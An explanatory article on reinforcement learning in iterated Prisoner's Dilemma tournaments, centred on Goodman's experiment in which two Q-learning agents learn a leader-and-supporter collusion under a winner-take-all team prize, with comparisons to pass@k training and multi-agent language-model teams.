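# Reinforcement learning for teams in winner-take-all iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

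## The game, the tournament and Q-learning

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it and added the story of two prisoners questioned separately. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same pair plays the game repeatedly. This version is a standard model in biology, economics and political science for studying how cooperation can arise among self-interested parties. Much of the research uses computer tournaments, in which programs play each other in pairs and collect points.

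Most iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments rank every program by its own score. A rarer kind pays only the program with the highest total score and lets programs form teams that share the prize, so a team member can profit from losing on purpose. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (Goodman, 2018) puts two learning agents into such a tournament.

### One bout

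In a single bout both players choose at the same moment to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Nearly all the literature uses the same points, with player A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are usually labelled T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). Other values work as long as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

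The first inequality creates the dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection scores more in both cases, so game theorists call it dominant. The same is true for B, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The second inequality matters only once the game repeats. Two players who take turns exploiting each other alternate between 5 and 0, so each gets 5 points over two bouts, while steady cooperation would give each of them 6.

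A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single bout because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches to defection rises from 3 points to 5.

### Many bouts, and the last one

In a repeated game, defecting can reduce a player's later payoffs. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, and suppose the match continues with probability w after every bout. A player who keeps cooperating has an expected total of 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − w). A player who defects in the first bout gets 5 and then at most 1 a bout, for an expected total of at most 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good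 when w is one half or more, so two grim-trigger players are then in equilibrium and cooperate throughout. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever w is. The repeated game has many equilibria, and a player can't tell from the definition of equilibrium which one its opponent expects.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments that mixed classic programs with small language models. They varied the chance that each bout would be the last and told the models this chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%, which roughly matches the calculation above. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves at the 75% setting, where it died out of the population. Each setting ran only once, so the exact percentages deserve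 little weight.

Knowing which bout is last differs from thinking a bout is probably the last, because certainty lets players reason backwards from the end. In a match of exactly six bouts, nobody can punish a defection in the sixth, so a self-interested player defects there. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the fifth bout and defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bout, back to the first. This backward-induction argument assumes that both players care only for their own points, know the length of the match and expect the other to reason in the same way. People often play differently. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments in the game's early years and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects played this way.

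The argument stops after one step against a program with a fixed rule. For example, if the opponent copies the player's previous move, the best a player can do over six bouts is to cooperate five times and then defect, which scores 20 points. Full cooperation scores 18 and constant defection 10. The argument also does not apply to a player who shares in its opponent's winnings, because such a player is no longer self-interested in the sense it requires.

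### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had written on the Prisoner's Dilemma to send in programs to play it. Fourteen entries, plus a program that chose at random, played a round robin of 200-bout matches. Each program also played a copy of itself, and total points decided the ranking. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first bout and then copies the opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500. Two programs that cooperated in every bout of a match would each score 600.

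Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it can at most win back points it has already lost, and it finishes level or up to five points behind. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full score table, in which tit-for-tat's poorest match is a loss by 225 to 230. It came first by losing narrowly and drawing at high scores. When they ranked the same fifteen programs by matches won, tit-for-tat came last. They also replayed the tournament in two stages, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners, over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests and the original runner-up won 30%. The programs were the same each time, so the winner depended a good deal on the scoring rule and format.

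Axelrod's second tournament drew 63 programs from entrants who had seen an analysis of the first but did not know how long the matches would be. Tit-for-tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code to run and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field was unusually favourable to tit-for-tat because many entrants had written programs to cooperate with it. In a field of 272 programs, Borufsen's came 16th, the highest of the original 63. Vincent Knight concludes in *A new preprint* (2025) that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

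Other large tournaments support the same conclusion. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analyzes 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies, with and without noise (a small chance that a move is reversed) and with fixed or random match lengths. No strategy did well everywhere, and plain tit-for-tat was outside the top fifteen in all four types of tournament. With fixed lengths and no noise, ten of the top fifteen were strategies that evolutionary or particle-swarm algorithms had tuned against a pool of opponents, and two more were programs that look up the match length and defect in the last two bouts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies. Against eleven human-written programs, the cooperative and neutral strategies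 scored well and the aggressive ones poorly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and let better-scoring strategies displace worse ones. Without noise, cooperative strategies were the type that took over most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Noise shrank or removed that lead. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models kept pace with the best of 240 classic strategies, but it contradicts itself on whether the models adapt faster than people do. In all of these contests each program plays for its own score, so the results provide little evidence about what a team with a common prize should do.

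### Five fixed opponents

Goodman trained his agents against five programs with fixed rules. The third column of the table gives each program's moves over six bouts against a player who defects twice and then cooperates four times. The last column gives each program's total after it plays one six-bout match against each of the other four.

| Opponent | Rule | Moves against D D C C C C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
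| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move | C D D C C C | 59 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect if the opponent defected in both of the last two bouts, otherwise cooperate | C C D C C C | 58 |
| Grudge | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect forever | C D D D D D | 59 |
| Defector | Always defect | D D D D D D | 64 |
| Cooperator | Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 54 |

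Grudge is another name for grim trigger, which finished seventh in Axelrod's first tournament and is listed there as Grudger in the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments*. A player can tell all five programs apart by defecting in the first two rounds, but Grudge will then never cooperate again. A single defection also permanently ends Grudge's cooperation, and it doesn't distinguish tit-for-two-tats from Cooperator, because both keep cooperating after it.

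Defector scores the most points of the five programs in six-bout matches. It scores 30 points against Cooperator, and six bouts are too few for the reciprocating programs to make up the difference by cooperating with one another. With nine bouts, tit-for-tat and Grudge each score 89 points to Defector's 88. Goodman writes that tit-for-tat would win the tournament without the learning agents. For six-bout matches, that is right only if every program also plays a copy of itself, as in Axelrod's tournaments, and even then Grudge ties for first place. The learners face two opponents that retaliate immediately after a first defection, one that waits for a second, and two that never change their behaviour.

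### Learning from points

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The state is the information on which the agent bases its next move. In Goodman's setup, the state is the full history of the match so far. For example, if the agent defected in the first bout and its opponent cooperated, the state is (D, C). Players cannot see whom they are facing, so they have only this history to base their moves on. Each further bout multiplies the number of possible histories by four. A policy is a rule that gives the next move for every history, such as tit-for-tat. The reward is the number the agent receives after a move, such as 5 points for defecting on a cooperator.

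Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, which count in full when γ is 1.

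Suppose an agent plays two-bout matches against tit-for-tat, with all entries at 0, α at one half and γ at 1. It opens with a defection and earns 5 points, so the entry for opening with D moves halfway from 0 to 5, to 2.5. In the second bout tit-for-tat retaliates, the agent defects again and earns 1, and the entry for that move rises to 0.5. The next time the agent opens with D, the update adds this 0.5 to the 5 points earned. The entry for opening with D moves halfway from 2.5 to 5.5, to 4. Over many matches it settles at 6, the total payoff from defecting twice. Opening with C is worth more, 8 points in total, because the agent earns 3 for mutual cooperation and then 5 for defecting in the second bout, too late for tit-for-tat to retaliate.

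An agent that always picked the action with the highest entry would never find this out, because the entry for C would stay at 0 and D's would always be higher. Random exploration solves this problem by having the agent ignore its table with a small probability ε and pick a move at random. The agent eventually opens with C, and repeated trials raise that entry past 6 towards 8.

All of this relies on tit-for-tat staying the same. Suppose the partner is instead a second learner that used to play like tit-for-tat but now defects in every bout. Opening with C and then defecting used to earn 8 points and now earns 1, but the table still lists 8. The first agent has to correct its estimate, and as its play changes, the other agent's estimates may become wrong too. This problem is called non-stationarity. Each learner's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it are also learning.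 The update rule has no term for the partner's learning and treats the latest outcome as evidence about a fixed environment.

Goodman's two agents face this difficulty with each other, while the other five programs stay fixed. Only one player in the tournament can win the prize, which the two agents share. They can communicate only through their moves, each of which gains or loses them points. Programmers won tournaments with colluding teams in 2004 and 2005, but they wrote the collusion in by hand. Goodman asked whether two agents could learn it.

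## What the winner-take-all team reward asks for

In Goodman's tournament, every pair of players meets, and then the player with the highest total collects all the points that anyone scored. Everyone else gets nothing, unless the winner belongs to a team, in which case the members split the points evenly. Goodman chose this rule to make collusion worthwhile. He compares it to markets in which one firm's early advantage keeps growing, and to first-past-the-post elections, which give power to a single winner however small the margin.

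In symbols, let Sᵢ be the total points of player i, and let the pot P be the sum of these totals over all players. Each member of a two-player team (players 1 and 2) receives:

R = P / 2, if max(S₁, S₂) > Sⱼ for every player j outside the team

R = 0, otherwise

The team wins if its better member finishes at least one point ahead of every outsider. Once it has that lead, its reward grows whenever any player scores more, including a rival. Each bout adds 6 points to the pot if both players cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. If both learners always cooperated in a six-bout tournament against Goodman's five programs, the pot would reach its maximum of 678 points, but Defector would finish first with 124 points and take the whole pot.

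Goodman's equations for the best single policy and the best pair of policies use a different rule. They compare the two players' scores within each match, so a winner would have to beat every opponent head to head. Nobody can do that with Defector in the field, because Defector never scores less than its opponent in any bout, so the reward would always be zero. The formula above follows his text and his equation for the Q-learning reward, which both compare totals over the whole tournament. Goodman also describes the pot as all players' points in one place and as all the other players' points in another. This changes the size of the prize but not who wins it.

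### A six-bout tournament

The following example adds a team of two hand-written policies to the five fixed programs. The team has a leader, which is meant to win, and a supporter, which gives up points to help the leader win. Goodman calls them master and servant. The two policies illustrate the pattern his agents learned, but they don't copy any agent's learned policy.

- The leader defects in bout 1. If the opponent cooperated, the leader cooperates in bout 2; otherwise it defects for the rest of the match. If the opponent cooperated in bout 2 as well, the leader finishes with D, C, D, D. Otherwise it defects to the end.
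- The supporter cooperates in bout 1. If the opponent also cooperated, the supporter defects for the rest of the match. If the opponent defected, the supporter cooperates once more and looks at the opponent's second move. It cooperates to the end if that move was C and defects to the end if it was D.

The supporter recognises the leader because no other player in this field opens with D and then C. The table shows both teammates' moves in every match and the resulting points, with the teammate's points first.

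| Opponent | Leader's moves | Points | Supporter's moves | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C D D D D | 13–8 | C D D D D D | 12–7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | D C D C D D | 26–6 | C D D D D D | 16–6 |
| Grudge | D C D D D D | 9–9 | C D D D D D | 12–7 |
| Defector | D D D D D D | 6–6 | C C D D D D | 4–14 |
| Cooperator | D C D C D D | 26–6 | C D D D D D | 28–3 |
| Teammate | D C D C D D | 26–6 | C C C C C C | 6–26 |
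| **Total** | | **106** | | **78** |

Against tit-for-tat, for example, the leader earns 5 points by defecting in the first bout. In the second, the leader cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates and earns 5. In the third, tit-for-tat copies that cooperation and the leader defects for another 5. Both then defect three times, so the leader wins 13–8.

The five programs also score points against one another. With those points included, the leader finishes first with 106 points, followed by Defector (84), the supporter (78), Grudge (75), tit-for-tat (74), tit-for-two-tats (70) and Cooperator (63). The pot is 550 points, so the leader and the supporter each receive 275, even though the supporter finishes third.

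Goodman's agents can learn how long a match lasts, so they can easily win without collusion by defecting in the last bout, when nobody can retaliate. A single learner that played tit-for-tat for five bouts and then defected would score 85 points against the five programs, none of which would score more than 74. To force more interesting strategies, Goodman gave the learning agents a handicap of 3 points per opponent. This would reduce the learner's score by 15 points to 70, behind tit-for-tat, Grudge and Defector.

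In the seven-player example, each learner has six opponents, so the handicap is 18 points. The leader's score drops to 88, which still beats Defector's by 4. If the handicap affects only the ranking, the pot stays at 550.

The supporter's sacrifice now decides the result. If the teammates could recognise each other without losing points and cooperated in all six bouts of their match, each would score 18 points in it, and their joint points from the match would rise from 32 to 36. But the leader would finish with 98 points, or 80 after the handicap, so Defector would win with 84 and the team would get nothing. If the handicap counted only the five opponents outside the team, the leader would have 83 and would still lose. With no handicap, cooperation would be the better plan, because the leader would win with 98 points and the pot would grow to 554.

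Defector is therefore the strongest rival in six-bout matches, and it is also the strongest of the five programs when they play without the learners. In that smaller tournament, tit-for-tat and Grudge would overtake it only if each program's match against its own copy counted, with 77 points each to Defector's 70. The software that Goodman used plays such matches but leaves them out of the scores, as the worked example in the Axelrod library's *Access tournament results* shows. In that example, a four-player tournament with ten-bout matches, Defector scores 78 points, and tit-for-tat and Grudge score 69 each.

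### Other things a team could maximise

A designer could instead reward each agent for its own score, for the team's total score or for the score of the team's best member. The next table lists four changes to the team's play and shows where these objectives differ from Goodman's. It gives the leader's and supporter's points before the handicap.

| Change to the team's play | Leader | Supporter | Leader after handicap | Best outsider | Pot | Reward per member |
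|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 78 | 88 | 84 | 550 | 275 |
| Supporter maximises its own score against the leader | 91 | 83 | 73 | 84 | 540 | 0 |
| Teammates always cooperate with each other | 98 | 90 | 80 | 84 | 554 | 0 |
| Supporter cooperates with everyone | 106 | 78 | 88 | 100 | 615 | 0 |
| Supporter cooperates with Cooperator in the last two bouts | 106 | 74 | 88 | 84 | 552 | 276 |

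An agent rewarded for its own score has no reason to be a supporter. Its best reply to the leader's policy is to cooperate twice and then defect four times, which earns it 11 points instead of 6. The leader's score in the match then falls from 26 to 11, and the team loses the tournament.

Rewarding the sum removes that conflict, since a point is worth the same whoever scores it. This suits work in which everyone's results add up. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trains a language model to run small organisations, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight as specialists, and reinforces every copy according to the total reward they collect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding the sum favours full cooperation between teammates, which raises their combined total from 184 to 188. But it gives them no reason to concentrate their points in one member, which is the only way to win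 this tournament.

A supporter trained on the best member's score would have a reason to give the leader as many points as it could. But its matches against outsiders wouldn't affect its reward, so it might as well cooperate with everyone. Defector would then score 30 points against the supporter instead of 14 and overtake the leader. The leader and the supporter would have the same scores as in the original example, 106 and 78, but the team would earn nothing instead of 550 points. Therefore, no formula that uses only the teammates' scores can reproduce Goodman's reward.

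The pot also gives the supporter a reason to cooperate with Cooperator in the last two bouts, since by bout 5 it can tell Cooperator from the other programs. The supporter loses 4 points by doing so, and Cooperator gains 6. The team's summed score falls and its best score stays the same, but each member's reward rises from 275 to 276. One more cooperative move towards Defector, in bout 3, would add 3 points to the original pot but bring Defector level with the leader at 88. The team would then receive nothing, and this sharp drop later makes training unstable.

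In Goodman's experiment with a single learner, both parts of the reward affected what the agent learned. The agent first learned a hostile strategy that was just good enough to win. With more training, it cooperated more with tit-for-tat and occasionally gave in to Defector, which increased the prize.

Human teams have pursued a similar aim in tournaments without a pot. The hand-written agents that won the 2004 recreation of Axelrod's contest recognised one another and colluded, and the University of Southampton (2004) announced the result as a victory for the team. Economists study a related case, the "best-shot" group contest, in which a group's performance depends only on its largest individual investment. In the model of *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025), the best-performing group wins a prize that benefits all its members, so each member is tempted to let someone else invest.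 Goodman's supporter can't free-ride in this way, because the points it gives up are part of the leader's winning score. Since both members receive half of the same pot, the same outcomes are also better for both, which unequal shares would not guarantee.

### Training on the best of k attempts

Language models are often judged by the best of several attempts. For example, a model might write k programs for the same task and succeed if any of them passes the tests. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When attempts receive graded scores, the objective is the expected highest score. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) treats both objectives as special cases of a utility that depends on the whole set of responses.

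As in Goodman's tournament, only the best result counts. But the attempts are independent samples from one model, so no attempt can respond to another or transfer points to it. The way to improve the best of k is to take more risks. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the reward rises as a number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. A policy should aim well short of 1 if it gets one try, but closer if it gets more, because some tries can overshoot as long as one lands just below 1.

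Because the attempts are independent, it is also simple to work out what each one contributed. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, credit an attempt with the difference between the best score in the group and the best score without that attempt. If three attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the best one gets a credit of 0.3 and the others get none. By the same test, the team's entire prize in the tournament depends on the supporter, even though it scores much lower than the leader. Without the supporter, the leader would have 80 points, or 65 after a handicap for five opponents, and Defector would win with 70. Deleting the supporter's score from the results would not reveal this, because its play also affects the other players' scores.

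Some methods do give credit to failed attempts. In Walder and Karkhanis's method, if two of eight attempts are right and the target is the best of four, each right attempt gets a credit of 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.36. The wrong attempts get this much because a group of four that contains one of them will probably also contain a right one. This credit keeps the model exploring, but it doesn't reward help, since the failed attempts did nothing for the successful ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) compares the average best score of groups that include an attempt with that of groups that leave it out. These credits sum to zero across all attempts, which makes training less noisy.

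Training a model for the best of k attempts can lower its success rate on a single attempt. With ordinary training, Google's Gemma 2 9B solved 22.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark at the first attempt and 42.6% within 16 attempts. When Walder and Karkhanis trained it for the best of eight, it solved 20.7% and 48.4%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces such losses to the weight that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, puts on different problems. Raising the chance p of solving any one problem improves both single-attempt success and pass@k, but the gain in pass@k from a small increase in p is proportional to k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, this factor is about 3.8 on a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.002 on one it solves 70% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems, and changes that help with those can hurt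 performance on easy ones.

Goodman's setting is closer to recent work in which the attempts can help each other. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, train teams of language-model agents that work at the same time and can exchange messages. The team succeeds if any member finds the answer, and it loses up to a quarter of the reward for the text it generates. Jha and colleagues chose the best outcome over the sum because a sum would give a larger team more reward just for its size. They rejected an average because it would reward every agent for its own correct answer, so members would tend to work alone and try to agree only afterwards.

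In one of their tasks, each of four agents holds a private number, and one of them has to submit the complete sorted list. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, the success rate was 13%, and many agents stopped sending their numbers because doing so helped only their teammates. In a second task, a search through a maze of rooms, individual rewards worked about as well as the shared one, since every agent could reach the exit alone and use the others' reports to get there. These results, from small models and one training run per condition, suggest that a shared reward matters most when an agent gains nothing for itself by helping. Without a shared reward, Goodman's supporter has even less reason to help, because it can give the leader points only by cooperating with a player that may defect.

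## How the team is trained

Goodman gave each of the two learners its own Q-table and left them to learn their roles and signals in training. Each training episode is a round robin among the two learners and the five fixed programs. After each episode, one learner updates its Q-table using its own moves and the tournament's result. The training runs in the paper last 20,000 episodes.

### States and policies

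Since the state is the history of the match so far, there are 4ᵏ possible states after k bouts, starting from a single empty history. A player needs a move before each of the n bouts, so the number of states that call for a decision is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4ⁿ⁻¹ = (4ⁿ − 1)/3

With six bouts there are 1,365 states, and the table holds an estimate for C and an estimate for D in each. Goodman's printed definition also includes the 4,096 histories of finished matches, which have no moves left to choose.

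Earlier researchers had reduced the history to a few features, such as the most recent moves. Goodman kept all of it because he thought a reduced history would limit what the agents could communicate. The agents can also tell from a full history which bout they are in, so they can learn when a match is about to end.

He gives the size of the policy space as O(2ⁿ), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to 2ⁿ. But 2ⁿ counts only the ways to fix all n moves in advance, of which there are 64 for six bouts. A policy can also react to the opponent's moves. In a two-bout match, a player chooses an opening move, a reply to an opening C and a reply to an opening D, which gives 8 possible plans rather than 4. In general, a plan needs a move for every sequence the opponent may have played so far. The player's own earlier moves follow from the plan, so they add no further choices. That makes 1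 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 choices, with two options for each.

| Bouts | Decision states | Fixed sequences of moves | Distinct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2³ = 8 |
| 4 | 85 | 16 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |
| 6 | 1,365 | 64 | 2⁶³ ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 | 21,845 | 256 | 2²⁵⁵ ≈ 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ |
| 10 | 349,525 | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²³ ≈ 9.0 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Q-learning estimates each state separately, and every plan that passes through a state can use the same estimate, so it doesn't have to test these plans one by one. The table still grows about fourfold with each extra bout. Matches of 200 bouts, as in Axelrod's first tournament, would need about 10¹²⁰ states, so a full-history table is practical only for short matches.

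### From the tournament result to single moves

The reward depends on the final ranking, but Q-learning needs a reward value after every move, so Goodman gave the learners the ordinary points for each bout and corrected the total at the end. A losing player forfeits the points it has collected, and the winner receives the other players' points in the final round.

In the seven-player example, the leader collects 106 points and the supporter 78. Each should end up with 275, so the leader's final correction is +169 and the supporter's is +197. If Defector had won, the corrections would have been −106 and −78, leaving both with 0. Goodman doesn't specify how he divided a correction among an agent's six matches.

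He notes that how the reward is divided among moves doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the total is right, although it may affect how easily the agent finds that policy. This is true if later rewards count in full, which requires a discount factor γ of 1, but the paper gives no value for γ. If γ were 0.9, a correction in the sixth bout would count for only 59% of its size in the estimate for the opening move.

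A harder problem is that the correction depends on every match, but the state describes only one. Suppose the leader defects against Cooperator in the last bout of two tournaments, after the same history in each. In one tournament, the team wins and the leader gets a large bonus. In the other, the supporter gives Defector too many points and the leader loses everything. The leader's table doesn't include the standings, so the difference looks random, and the estimate drifts towards an average of the two outcomes.

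Goodman also used experience replay, which means applying the update rule to the same recorded moves more than once. Each learner makes 36 moves in a six-bout tournament, and he used each record five times, for 180 updates. Replay can help a late reward affect the estimates for early moves. If the updates run from the first bout to the last, the first pass adds the final correction to the estimate for bout 6. The next pass carries it back to bout 5, and the fifth pass carries it to bout 2. Updates in the opposite order would carry it back to bout 1 in one pass. The paper doesn't give the order.

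### Exploration and learning rate

Goodman writes that he set both the chance of a random move, ε, and the learning rate, α, in proportion to the episode number raised to the power 3/4. That would make the agents more random as they learned, so he presumably meant −3/4.

He doesn't give the constant of proportionality either. If it were 1, ε would fall to 3% by episode 107 and to 0.06% by the end. An agent would then make at most about 265 random choices against its partner in all of training. That seems too few for the near-exhaustive search that Goodman reports, so the constant was probably larger. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try several values, and the choice can affect how long the agents take to converge. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained two Q-learners in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with different rates of exploration decay, and one setting took longer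 to converge than the others.

The learning rate never falls below 0.03. At that rate, five updates towards the same target move an estimate about 14% of the way there, and the weight of an old result halves after about 23 updates. The minimum rate lets an agent keep adapting when its partner changes, but it also keeps the estimates from settling completely.

### Taking turns

To reduce non-stationarity, Goodman let one agent learn for 300 episodes while the other's table stayed fixed, and then swapped them. During its turn, the learner faces a nearly constant environment, which suits Q-learning. A run of 20,000 episodes allows about 67 turns.

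The fixed agent still chooses a random move with a probability of up to 0.01. Half of these random moves match its policy, so at the full 0.01 it departs from its policy in about nine of the 300 six-bout matches that the teammates play during a turn. These departures allow the learner to encounter any of the 1,365 states in those matches. If its partner were perfectly predictable, it could encounter only 63, however much it explored.

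Training the agents in turns doesn't remove the coordination problem, because each agent can find only improvements that work with its partner's current policy. An agent gains nothing by sending a signal that its partner ignores, or by learning to answer a signal that its partner never sends. The fixed opponents may have helped with this. Goodman found that the trained leader plays the same moves against its partner as against tit-for-two-tats, so it could have learned those moves without a cooperative partner. The partner would then have needed only to learn to go along with them.

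### The handicap

Goodman's handicap of 3 points per opponent stops the learners from winning just by defecting in the last bout. That defection gains 2 points against each program that is still cooperating, which is less than the handicap.

In six-bout matches, the deduction also makes a teammate necessary. A deterministic policy can score at most 85 points against the five fixed programs, or 70 after a 15-point deduction. Defector scores 64 points against the other four programs and at least 1 point in each of the six bouts against the learner, so it finishes with at least 70. A lone learner can therefore tie for first place at best, unless it makes random moves and gets lucky.

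Goodman nevertheless reports that a lone learner found a winning strategy, but he doesn't say whether the handicap applied to it. If he used the same five opponents and scoring, then by this calculation the learner must have played with a smaller handicap or none.

### Training results

By the end of training, the leader's table contained estimates for 92% of the possible states and the supporter's for 96%. Goodman calls this a near-exhaustive search. If the figures refer to six-bout matches, most of those estimates must come from matches between the teammates, because a learner can reach only 233 of the 1,365 states against the five fixed programs. High coverage is weak evidence of accuracy, since a single visit is enough to put an estimate in the table.

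Goodman writes that the agents can learn a winning policy for the six-bout tournament within the first 500 of the 20,000 episodes. If he means the team, the first agent would have completed one turn by then and the second would still be in its first. But he goes on to describe the lone learner, whose policy he shows at episode 500, so the claim may apply only to that agent.

Training reliably produced winning teams when matches lasted more than five bouts, and performance fell little as matches got longer. Goodman measured this by the median result over the last 10% of training episodes, so a team could count as a winner even if it lost nearly half of those episodes. He doesn't explain why shorter matches were harder. They may leave too few bouts for transferring points after teammates have recognised each other, while the handicap stays the same. Short matches also favour Defector.

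The lone learner makes it easier to see how the reward shapes a policy, because no partner is changing at the same time. Its policy was hostile at episode 500, and Goodman shows milder play at episodes 10,000 and 20,000.

The six-bout scores show why the learner has a reason to become milder, but only up to a point. Without a handicap, a learner that plays tit-for-tat and defects in the last bout finishes with 85 points to Defector's 74. If it cooperates with Defector in two more bouts, it still wins by 83 to 82, and the pot grows by 6 points. If it did so in a third, Defector would win the tournament.

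### Training for an individual score

Most earlier training for Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments aimed at the highest individual score. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies this way against more than 170 opponents, mainly using evolutionary algorithms. By default, a run starts with 40 candidate strategies, tests each against every opponent, keeps the best 10 and replaces the rest with altered and recombined versions. This repeats for 500 generations. The algorithm compares whole strategies by their overall results, so it doesn't need to calculate how much each move contributed to the reward.

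These strategies used condensed histories of the match. The most successful was a lookup table based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. Each of these six moves had two possibilities, so the table had 64 entries however long the match was. Other strategies used small neural networks that received counts of past moves and some of the moves themselves.

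Teammates can still signal to each other with some condensed histories. The 64-entry table keeps the opponent's first two moves, which are all that the supporter in the seven-player example needs to recognise its leader. It would lose a longer signal or one sent later in the match, and it couldn't count bouts, so Goodman's objection to condensed histories is stronger for designs that need any of these. Harper and colleagues found that lookup tables that included the opening moves generally did better than those without them, even though their strategies had no teammates to recognise.

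They tested the results in a tournament of 176 strategies, which they ran 50,000 times. Each match lasted 200 bouts, but the players didn't know the length. They had trained all eleven of the strategies with the highest median scores to maximise points. The 64-entry table came first, with an average of 2.955 points per bout, close to the 3 points of constant mutual cooperation. It beat its opponent in only about 48 of 175 matches, while Defector did so in about 162. The best strategies never defected first, whereas Goodman's leader opens with a defection and then exploits its own partner.

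The difference in objectives probably explains much of this contrast, though the match lengths and opponents also differ. Harper and colleagues provide a more direct comparison within their own project. They trained some strategies to take over a population in which higher-scoring strategies produce more copies. Two of the resulting strategies used a handshake, an opening sequence that identifies other copies. Under this objective, points earned by a copy help the strategy spread, so recognising copies is useful even without a team prize.

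Harper and colleagues also tested strategies with noise, which Goodman did not. When each move had a 5% chance of being reversed, a hand-written program designed for noise came first, followed by two strategies trained with noise. At that rate, about 46% of six-bout matches would contain at least one reversed move. A full-history table treats the resulting history as a separate state and has no built-in way to apply what it has learned about similar ones. Harper and colleagues also warn that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. This is a larger concern for Goodman's agents, which trained against only five programs.

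### Later experiments

Web searches by title and author found no later paper that cites or repeats Goodman's experiment. The training results therefore depend on a single preprint about teams of two. Later experiments share parts of his setup, but each leaves out the hidden identities, the common prize or the learning.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) trained 30 agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a team reward. The agents used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network. Each agent saw its opponent's team number, so it did not need to identify teammates by their moves.

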